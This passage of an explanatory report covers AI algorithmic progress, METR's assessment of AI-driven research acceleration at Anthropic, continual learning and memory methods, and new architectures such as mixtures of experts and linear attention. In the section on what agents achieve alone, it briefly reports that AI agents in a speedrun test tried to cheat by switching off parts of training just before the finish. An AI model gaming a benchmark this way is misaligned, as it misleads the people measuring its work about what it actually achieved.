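| NanoGPT speedrun | Quality of one small model, measured in training time | Nearly 6 times |
| Scher | Benchmark scores that a larger model reached earlier | Up to 60 times |

The rows mostly measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. The figure of 3 is the most relevant to the room left in pre-training, although its data stop in 2023. The figure of 60 is more useful for estimating how soon a small company can copy today's best model. Using it to predict progress at the frontier would be a serious mistake. A developer there has no stronger model to learn from, so keeping its compute constant for a year would not give it a model equivalent to one trained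 with 60 times as much.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Measuring a method on small models can give the wrong answer even when everyone agrees on the definition. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace a claimed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. They removed important innovations one by one from small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added a further factor of less than ten.

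Most of the missing gain came from the change of architecture from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The loss of transformers falls faster as compute grows, so their advantage is larger at larger scales. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^20 FLOP, and that this factor doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP, the reduction would be a factor of 128. A team that tested the method only at 10^20 FLOP would measure just the factor of 2, and would need much more compute to get the larger savings.

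Compute and efficiency are therefore less independent than the multiplication at the start suggests. Some of the measured efficiency gains came from training runs getting larger, which made better use of existing methods, so those gains will stop if runs stop growing.

Muon, the best-known recent change to the training algorithm itself, shows the opposite pattern in some tests. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns each batch of errors into changes to the parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, chooses a step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute, and then used a version of it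 to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues tuned the rival optimisers with equal care and found much smaller gains. The best Muon-type optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Published results probably differ largely because some teams tuned their AdamW baseline better than others. At an overall pace of threefold improvement a year, a factor of 2 is worth between seven and eight months of progress, and a factor of 1.1 about one month. Both are useful, but neither alone would explain the gains of 2026.

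### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what efficiency contributes at the frontier. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and RL, compute figures for each area, and records of how much Anthropic spends on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff. In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

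METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved on AECI 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, most of the METR staff involved settled on a factor of about 2, and said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the first year of reasoning models, so this result doesn't simply reflect the acceleration that came with them. But METR warns that Anthropic's growth in its early years may have been unusually low. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

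The estimate also relies on models that outsiders cannot test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three internal models that finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, excluded the newest of these models and was 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

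METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute may have kept growing and contributed as much each year as before, but that would not explain why progress sped up. METR's finding does not rule out more compute for experiments or more staff as causes, and METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons its conclusion could be too strong.

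METR attributes around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase. Anthropic would otherwise have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI assistance makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been.

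This is far below the staff's own estimates in informal polls, where people using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Someone who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the processors to run it.

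Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) made a more objective estimate, using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He argues that, under standard economic models, a researcher's total output therefore more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. In one such model, output is code raised to the power *s*, times all other work raised to the power 1 − *s*. With *s* at one third, eight times the code gives exactly twice the output. The assumption about the code's quality and concision is the weak point, since language models can be wordy. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

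OpenAI, by contrast, credits automation with only a smaller part of the fall in its pre-training loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts may both be right. AI assistance could have helped Anthropic's RL and benchmark work much more than it helped OpenAI's pre-training, or the companies may be at different stages.

The redactions are a serious weakness. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. It counts in METR's favour that the result went against the expectations of its staff, who had thought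 a substantial acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on compute.

The conclusion applies to what METR calls well-specified tasks. AECI consists largely of problems with checkable answers, and METR is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader work. METR also says AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, so AECI could either overstate or understate the acceleration in broader work.

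### What agents achieve by themselves

METR also used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure how much AI agents can improve training efficiency without human help. According to The Decoder, each agent started from a record set in March 2026, which followed 77 earlier improvements, and could spend up to $10,000 on computing and its own running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

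METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. With $10,000, they would have found an improvement of about 4 per cent. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and the best horizon in this test was $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable, but most of them only adjusted settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

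Anthropic's own figures seem to show the opposite. Tom's Hardware reports on a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the contrast probably comes from the starting point, since ordinary code contains a lot of waste and the volunteers had removed most of it from the speedrun by March 2026. Making neglected code 52 times as fast saves a company real money, but only once, and a frontier developer's main training code has already had plenty of attention.

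The speedrun result is also partly out of date, because METR tested none of the models released in the summer of 2026. One of these, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar games. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 per cent. The agents also worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. A person who can recognise promising ideas might get far more out of the same agent. To find out, METR would need to compare the same researchers with and without AI. In some cases in its earlier work, people did worse with AI than without it.

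### Whether ideas run out before AI finds more

Pachocki's scenario for 2027, a rush of pre-training advances like the recent one in mathematics, goes well beyond anything the agents in that test achieved. In OpenAI's post, he argues that a step change could come from AI contributing to one part of the research, pre-training algorithms, while people still do much of the rest. He says the usual discussion, about when AI will automate all AI research, misses this possibility.

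The argument against further gains is that developers find the easiest improvements first. They could correct the balance between model size and data only once, and post-training gave large gains for little spending only while they neglected it. Having neglected one stage is weak evidence that they are neglecting another. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl are more hopeful in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Because scores rose sharply in 2025 without larger training runs, they concluded that more clever techniques are waiting to be discovered.

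METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Progress speeds up if better models accelerate research by more than the research needed for each doubling of efficiency grows, and otherwise slows down. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the remaining ideas are harder, but also produces models that make research 1.3 times as fast as before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 6.9 months and the one after that takes 8. If the models make research 1.8 times as fast instead, those two doublings take 5 months and 4.2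 months. METR's estimate of a doubled pace suggests that Anthropic has recently been closer to the second case. But the estimate covers a single year, and part of the gain may have come from many researchers getting AI assistance for the first time, which a company can't repeat.

Mathematics may also be a misleading precedent for pre-training research, because checking a proof doesn't require a data centre. Testing an idea for pre-training requires an experiment, which must be large if the idea's benefit grows with scale. Testing a hundred ideas, each with a hundredth of the final run's compute, uses as much compute as the run itself. If AI systems do begin to produce good ideas faster than people can test them, developers will need more compute for experiments, and those with the most processors will find out first which ideas work.

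## What longer memory could add

More compute and better methods improve a model until its developer releases it. After that, anything it learns while working for a user is lost unless it is stored outside the model. A model that remembered its work could keep improving without a new training run. Some researchers think this is the most important gain still missing, while others think developers can get most of the benefit with tools they already have.

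A language model can draw on three kinds of memory. The context window holds the text the model is working on, including its own earlier output, and the model can use all of it directly. An outside store, such as a file of notes or a searchable database, can be almost any size, but the model sees only the parts that it or a search program copies into the context window. The model's weights hold the knowledge and skills it learned in training. The model doesn't have to look these up, but adding to them means changing the weights.

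In current products, nothing passes from the context window into the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

### What a long context costs

Most large language models are transformers, which read their context through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens. It then averages their values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The size of this cache is:

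bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × width of each head × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value for each token. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token. A million tokens therefore need about 330 GB. A model of this shape typically has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache would be more than twice as large as the model. The cache alone would fill more than four H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each.

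Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that the attention computation for each new token also grows in proportion to the length of the context. Reading a text twice as long therefore takes about four times as much attention computation.

A million tokens would cover about ten working days of listening or reading. Someone who listens or reads at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in 72,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Six months of work, or about 125 days, would come to 12.5 million tokens and require a 4.1 TB cache. Holding that cache in memory would take 52 H100s, which at $2 per processor-hour would cost over $100 for every hour the agent worked. Pictures and video would add much more.

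Keeping everything in an ordinary context window is practical for a project of a few days but not for a long career. Sparse and linear attention can considerably reduce the computing resources required, but this helps only if the model uses the context well.

### Accepting a long text and using it

According to *Select-TTT* (2026), benchmark studies show that models use much less context than the maximum input length developers advertise.

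In the simplest tests, a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reports several of these tests on small models trained from scratch. In a text of 16,000 tokens, an ordinary transformer found a single hidden number 94 per cent of the time, but a long random identifier only 41 per cent. When it had to answer several queries about the same text, it scored 59 per cent at 4,000 tokens and 30 per cent at 16,000. Frontier models are much larger and would do better, but the results show how much the score depends on the task. A developer that reports only how often a model finds a single number can make a long context look more useful than it is.

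Behrouz and colleagues report that large models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens on BABILong, a benchmark that requires reasoning about facts scattered through a long text. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

Finding a fact is also much easier than learning from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning directly with six sequences of related problems, each with a hidden pattern that a model can discover only by working through them. In one sequence, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with at most 15 exploratory queries for each answer. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. A model that learns these details early can answer later questions with far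 fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so the model also has to detect that some of what it learned is now wrong.

Strong models may do well on such tasks without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it)

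If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent. The best result in the study was 25.4 per cent, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved simply by keeping the full history of its work in the context window.

Even with its experience available, the model therefore missed most of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues found that models often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. They also relied too much on the most recent problems. In a task about conflicting medical studies, no system learned much. Making the context window ten times as large would not fix these failures.

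Better models might learn more, but general ability did not guarantee this in the study. Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 19.5 per cent, even though it is stronger than Sonnet 4.6 on most tests. However, the study used models released by April 2026, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that newer models are much better at working out unfamiliar environments.

### Notes and summaries

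Writing notes is the obvious way to avoid an ever-growing context. A model can keep its own notes, or a separate program can extract memories from its work and fetch the relevant ones later. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also compact their context by replacing a long history with a summary.

Asawa and colleagues compared several of these methods with keeping the full history. The table shows the normalised gain of each, in per cent.

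| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Notes that the model keeps itself | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Coding agent that summarises its history | 23.9 | 14.6 | not tested |
| Searchable memories (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2 | not tested |
| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | not tested | 8.6 | not tested |

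Asawa and colleagues conclude that the simple method beats dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for notes with Claude and GPT, but not in general. Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model and cost the same, about $18 a run. With Gemini, notes did slightly better than the full history, but within the margin of error. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the full history and Claude Code were tied at an average gain of 0.241 in July 2026.

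A good compressed memory can apparently match the full history on sequences of this length. But most of these sequences have only tens of problems, which favours the full history. Over months of work, when the full history no longer fits in the context window, notes and databases should have a bigger advantage. The benchmark does not test work of that length.

Notes can also make a model worse at the task itself. Sonnet scored much lower overall when it kept notes than when it had the full history, and the gap was too large to come from differences in learning alone. Writing and rereading notes seems to have interfered with the task.

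Notes and full histories also had different strengths. Asawa and colleagues measured two gains separately: the gain on the first problem after a change in the task, which depends on keeping older lessons, and the gain on later problems, which depends on learning new ones. Sonnet with notes was best at carrying lessons across a change, while systems with full histories adapted faster to new conditions. GPT-5.4 with a full history carried over almost nothing. A system that kept recent work in full and older lessons as notes might do better than either, and RL could train a model to decide what to write down, which would make better memory partly a gain from post-training.

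### Weights that change during use

Some researchers want the model to store what it reads by updating its weights. The usual name for this is test-time training, where "test time" means the period when a trained model is in use.

The method of Tandon and colleagues starts from a transformer whose attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. As the model reads, it tries to predict each token, just as in pre-training. After every thousand tokens or so, the software adjusts some of the weights to make those tokens more predictable:

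new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the loss on those tokens

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and η sets the size of the step. A 128,000-token text produces about 128 such updates. When an early passage drops out of the attention window, some of its content remains in the updated weights.

Updating the weights during use works poorly on a model with ordinary pre-training, which optimizes the weights to predict text without further updates. Tandon and colleagues instead looked for starting weights that would predict well after the updates. During training, they ran the updates on each text as the model would in use, measured the loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to lower it. In a toy model without attention, the updates helped only a little from ordinary starting weights, but with the prepared weights the model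 did almost as well as one with full attention.

They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens. Measured by loss, their method used longer contexts as well as full attention did, and its loss at 128,000 tokens was slightly lower. It was also 2.7 times as fast at that length, because the computation for each new token did not depend on how many tokens came before it.

The result is impressive, but it concerns average loss, and a model can predict most of a book well while forgetting a phone number on page three. This design also uses the changed weights in place of a long context for only one text at a time. The model starts the next text from its original weights, so it doesn't get better at a job from one week to the next.

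*Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds a separate memory network to a model with a limited attention window. The memory's weights change as the model reads, and they change most when the text differs from what the memory predicts. Older content fades gradually to make room. A third component holds fixed information about the task.

Google did not release the code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system at a small scale. The memory helped in each test that compared versions with and without it. In film recommendation, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.44, slightly below the 0.45 of an established method. They also froze the rest of the network and kept training only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training made it worse. Di Nepi and colleagues suspect that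 the frozen parts could not use what the memory had stored. Their models were tiny and processed only 32 to 128 tokens at a time in most tests, so a larger system might behave differently.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues generalised the idea of a changing memory. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the weights never change after training. Their architecture, Hope, adds layers that change at several speeds in between. Fast layers adapt to the current passage and soon forget it, while slower ones retain useful information for longer. Hope also contains a modified version of Titans that partly controls its own updates.

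The table combines two sets of their results. The models in the first two columns had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The models in the retrieval tests were trained on about 50 billion tokens.

| Architecture | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average on common-sense tests | One hidden number in 16,000 tokens | The right item among several in 16,000 tokens |
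|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 17.9 | 53.4% | 94% | 61% |
| Titans | 15.6 | 56.8% | 75% | 8% |
| Hope | 14.4 | 58.0% | 78% | 15% |
| Hope with full attention | not reported | not reported | 94% | 61% |

Hope predicted text better than the transformer but was far worse at retrieving details, as one would expect from a fixed-size memory, which has to discard most of its input. Restoring full attention raised retrieval to the transformer's level but no higher, and it also brings back the growing cache.

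The experiments on learning are more encouraging. Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked them to translate into English. An ordinary model could do this when given one language at a time, but when it had to learn one after the other, its performance fell almost to its starting level. Hope with three extra levels of memory performed almost as well as when the languages were tested separately. On BABILong, a small Hope model still did well at 10 million tokens, though only after training on that kind of task.

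All these comparisons come from the people who designed the architecture, and Muon, discussed in the previous section, shows that an advantage can shrink in larger models and against better-tuned alternatives. Much of the research is still done at small scale. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), from October, used models with 124 million and 760 million parameters and contexts of 32,000 tokens. Larger models are now easier to test because a newer method, In-Place TTT, updates layers that an existing model already has. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) builds on this method, and *Select-TTT* applies a version of it to Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and is still far smaller than frontier models.

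### Why new learning erases old

Updating the weights can destroy earlier knowledge, because the same weights are used for many tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and even a network with two weights, *u* and *v*, can show it. Suppose its answer to question A is *u* + *v*, its answer to question B is *u*, and the correct answers are 2 and 0. If both weights start at 1, the network gets A right and B wrong. Training on B alone reduces *u* to 0 but leaves *v* at 1, because the answer to B doesn't depend on *v*. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen to 1, although both answers would be correct if *v* were 2.

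IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common remedies for forgetting. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which would lead the two-weight network to the solution that answers both questions. Regularisation limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Other methods add capacity for new skills. Tandon and colleagues chose a simple protection of this kind. They updated only the last quarter of the network's blocks and gave each of those a second layer that never changes and can keep the knowledge from pre-training. In Hope, the slower layers can still hold what a fast one has overwritten.

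Researchers disagree about how close they are to solving catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Behrouz and colleagues are more cautious. They say their method reduces forgetting in the tasks they studied but does not solve it in general, because a network of limited size has to forget something to make room for new information. If they are right, some forgetting is unavoidable, but a model could still learn to forget less useful information.

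Even a perfect learning method would make a product harder to run. A provider can now serve many users at once with one copy of the weights. If a model with 70 billion parameters changed all its weights for each user, the provider would have to store 140 GB per user and would lose most of the benefit of sharing one copy. A small set of extra weights for each user would take much less storage but hold less information. Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that people trust current models partly because their weights stay the same. A model that keeps learning could behave differently for each user, and its developer could no longer rely on a single round of testing before release.

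### Is continual learning the main gap?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that the lack of continual learning is a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve with practice. His human editors became very good because they noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked.

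Patel compares the way people teach language models to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play well after reading the notes. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thinks written summaries fail to convey the same sort of knowledge in many jobs. He saw this happen even in programming, where Claude Code would undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

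He expected the effect on employment to be large. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared, however much data companies collected about them. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn white-collar work on the job as easily and quickly as a person. He expected very rapid change after that, because copies of a model could work in every profession and combine what they learned.

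Other researchers see the same problem. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, expect a solution soon. In a March 2026 paper covered by The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that today's systems need teams of engineers to collect data and retrain them whenever conditions change, whereas children combine watching and trying things out without anyone organising it for them.

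One reply is that models already learn on the job, within a session. Patel concedes that when he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are poor but improve once he has rewritten a few paragraphs. The model then loses this understanding when the session ends. If that loss is the problem, a longer context and better notes might be enough, without a new way of learning. The results from Asawa and colleagues give this some support, since experience in the context window improved performance, though the gain was small compared with what was possible.

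Frequent retraining is another possibility. A forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* replied to Patel that developers could fine-tune a model on new data from its work every week, and eventually every day. This would be a clumsy substitute for continuous learning, but might work well enough until AI systems helped researchers find something better. He gave even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate.

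Compute would not prevent this. By the 6*ND* rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on one day's 100,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 could do in under two minutes at the efficiency assumed earlier. Even a thousand times as much training would take one chip about 29 hours and cost roughly $60. It is harder to make the model learn the right lesson from one day of experience without forgetting anything important.

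Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also replied to Patel. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what RL does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience. He regards both as differences of degree, and expects developers to compensate with large amounts of compute and practice tasks. A developer also only has to teach a skill once for every copy of the model to have it.

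That last advantage is very large for skills that many people need, such as using a spreadsheet, but much smaller for what one editor knows about one audience or for the unwritten habits of a single office. Retraining by the developer could therefore cover a lot of ordinary professional skill and still miss the kind of knowledge that Patel pays his editors for.

Six months later, Patel (2025) pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers pay an industry of suppliers to build RL environments for skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if they were close to a model that could learn like a person. The spending is reasonable evidence that developers did not expect such a model within months. But those environments also earn money now, and a company that expected a breakthrough in two years would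 still want a better product before then.

Programming is the strongest case for existing tools. Anthropic's staff began merging much more code while using models whose weights don't change as they work. This is consistent with Patel's argument, because a software project consists mostly of text that a model can read in a new session. If AI systems had taken over jobs where much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, that would be stronger evidence against him.

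### An experiment that could separate the two sides

Asawa and colleagues' method would be a good starting point, because it measures how much a system gains from experience rather than how good it was at the start. Their study included no systems that update their weights, but they hope others will add some.

A better test would give a frontier model several months of work in an unfamiliar organisation, far more than its context window could hold. One copy would have fixed weights, a long context, notes and a searchable record of everything it had done. A second copy would have the same tools and total budget, but would use part of that budget to fine-tune each night on the day's work. New human employees would do the same job. Researchers would also test both copies on unrelated tasks at regular intervals to see whether the nightly training was erasing older skills.

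If the copy with fixed weights improved as quickly as the employees, longer memory without changes to the weights would be enough. If that copy levelled off while the one with changing weights kept improving, changing the weights would be worthwhile. If both levelled off well below the employees, the main problem would be how little current models learn from each experience, wherever they store it.

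The researchers should score two kinds of task separately. Some tasks depend on facts that are easy to write down, such as which table contains the refunds. Others depend on judgement that people find hard to explain, such as which two minutes of an interview will interest the audience. If Patel is right, a model that relies on notes will do well on the first kind and badly on the second. If the copy with fixed weights also learned to choose good clips, his saxophone comparison would not be a good guide to what language models can learn from text.

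## Which new architectures could matter

Titans and Hope, two of the memory designs in the previous section, replace parts of the transformer. Researchers have proposed many other replacements, and the papers introducing them nearly always report better results than a transformer's. The room left for gains depends more on how this advantage changes as training runs grow than on its size in one experiment.

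Some new architectures reach any given loss with a fixed fraction of the usual compute. Others might save a larger fraction as compute increases. A few are meant for tasks that are too expensive with a transformer, such as keeping years of work in context.

### Fixed and growing advantages

Under a simple scaling law, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as a power of compute:

L − E = k × C^(−s)

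With the Chinchilla constants, *s* is about 0.15. Suppose design A lowers *k* just enough to halve the compute needed for any loss. Design B is no better than a transformer at 10^20 FLOP, but it has an *s* of 0.18. To match B, a transformer needs more compute by a factor of:

(C / 10^20)^(0.18/0.15 − 1) = (C / 10^20)^0.2

| Compute used by the new design (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain of A | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
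|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 16 |

A team that tested both at 10^20 FLOP would keep A and drop B. But at 10^26 FLOP, B's gain is eight times A's, and it grows by another factor of 1.6 with each further tenfold increase in compute.

The best evidence for an advantage like B's is the transformer's lead over LSTMs, which grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured it on models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the estimated loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. They also rebuilt an early transformer by undoing four later improvements, including the way it encodes word order. The early version was less efficient, but its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern version's, so those improvements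 behaved like A.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is roughly 350-fold when extrapolated to a budget of about 10^22 FLOP. This estimate is uncertain because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that changes in the slope contributed almost nothing. But the newer models in their published data were usually also larger, which makes it hard to distinguish a steeper slope from steady improvement over time. The controlled experiment is better evidence that slopes can differ, though not of how much they differ at the frontier.

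### Mixtures of experts

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through dozens of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and in a dense model every token uses all of them.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted outputs. Developers can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token.

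Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models to measure how much less compute a mixture of experts needs. In their largest comparison, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters that uses 0.85 billion of them for each token reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both had trained on the same trillion tokens, so the mixture of experts needed about a seventh of the compute, but it takes up nearly three times as much memory.

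Across the smaller models, the saving grew with compute. If that trend continues, mixtures of experts are a design like B. The big comparison doesn't establish that it does, because it tested the predicted saving at only one scale. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) offers some support from tests of tiny models. With 10 million active parameters, mixtures of experts did worse than dense models after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion.

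The theory is less encouraging. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives upper bounds on the error of mixture-of-experts models. As the number of active parameters grows, these bounds fall at the same rate as for dense models, and adding experts mainly changes the constants. The bounds describe the worst case, and he says that routers that learn to specialise could do better in practice.

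Hardware also limits how far developers can push the idea. If only arithmetic is counted, the best sparsity, roughly the share of experts that each token skips, rises with the budget. When *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds the limits of a real cluster to the calculation, the best sparsity stays between about 92 and 96 per cent at every budget. That range depends on the hardware assumed, and at least one large model has already exceeded it.

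Mixtures of experts also need more text than dense models. Under the formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted, the optimal amount of training text for 10^22 FLOP is about 320 billion tokens for a mixture of experts and 180 billion for a dense model. Jha and colleagues found that repeated text harms mixtures of experts more, so these models save compute partly by using more distinct text.

### Cheaper attention

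Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long contexts by limiting which earlier tokens the model attends to. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small, fast network called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention calculation uses only those with the highest scores. The model still has to store every token, so this saves computation more than memory.

DeepSeek's researchers ran a controlled test of a related method in *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025). They trained two 27-billion-parameter models on about 260 billion tokens, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model averaged 0.456 on nine benchmarks and the full-attention model 0.443, a small difference, so discarding most of the comparisons between tokens did no visible harm.

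Linear attention saves memory as well. It replaces the growing list of keys and values with a table of fixed size, which the model updates after each token. State-space models such as Mamba reach much the same place from a different starting point. In the version called Kimi Delta Attention, the update is:

new table = faded table + β × key × (new value − value that the faded table returns for this key)

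Suppose the faded table returns 3 for some key, the new value is 5 and β is 0.5. After the update, the table returns 4 for that key. The model corrects its memory instead of just adding new entries to old ones. It also learns how quickly each part of the table should fade.

Linear attention stores earlier text in a table of fixed size, so it can't keep every detail. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) used 72 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to study hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. The proportion of linear layers hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but recall of details improved clearly when more layers had full attention. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer.

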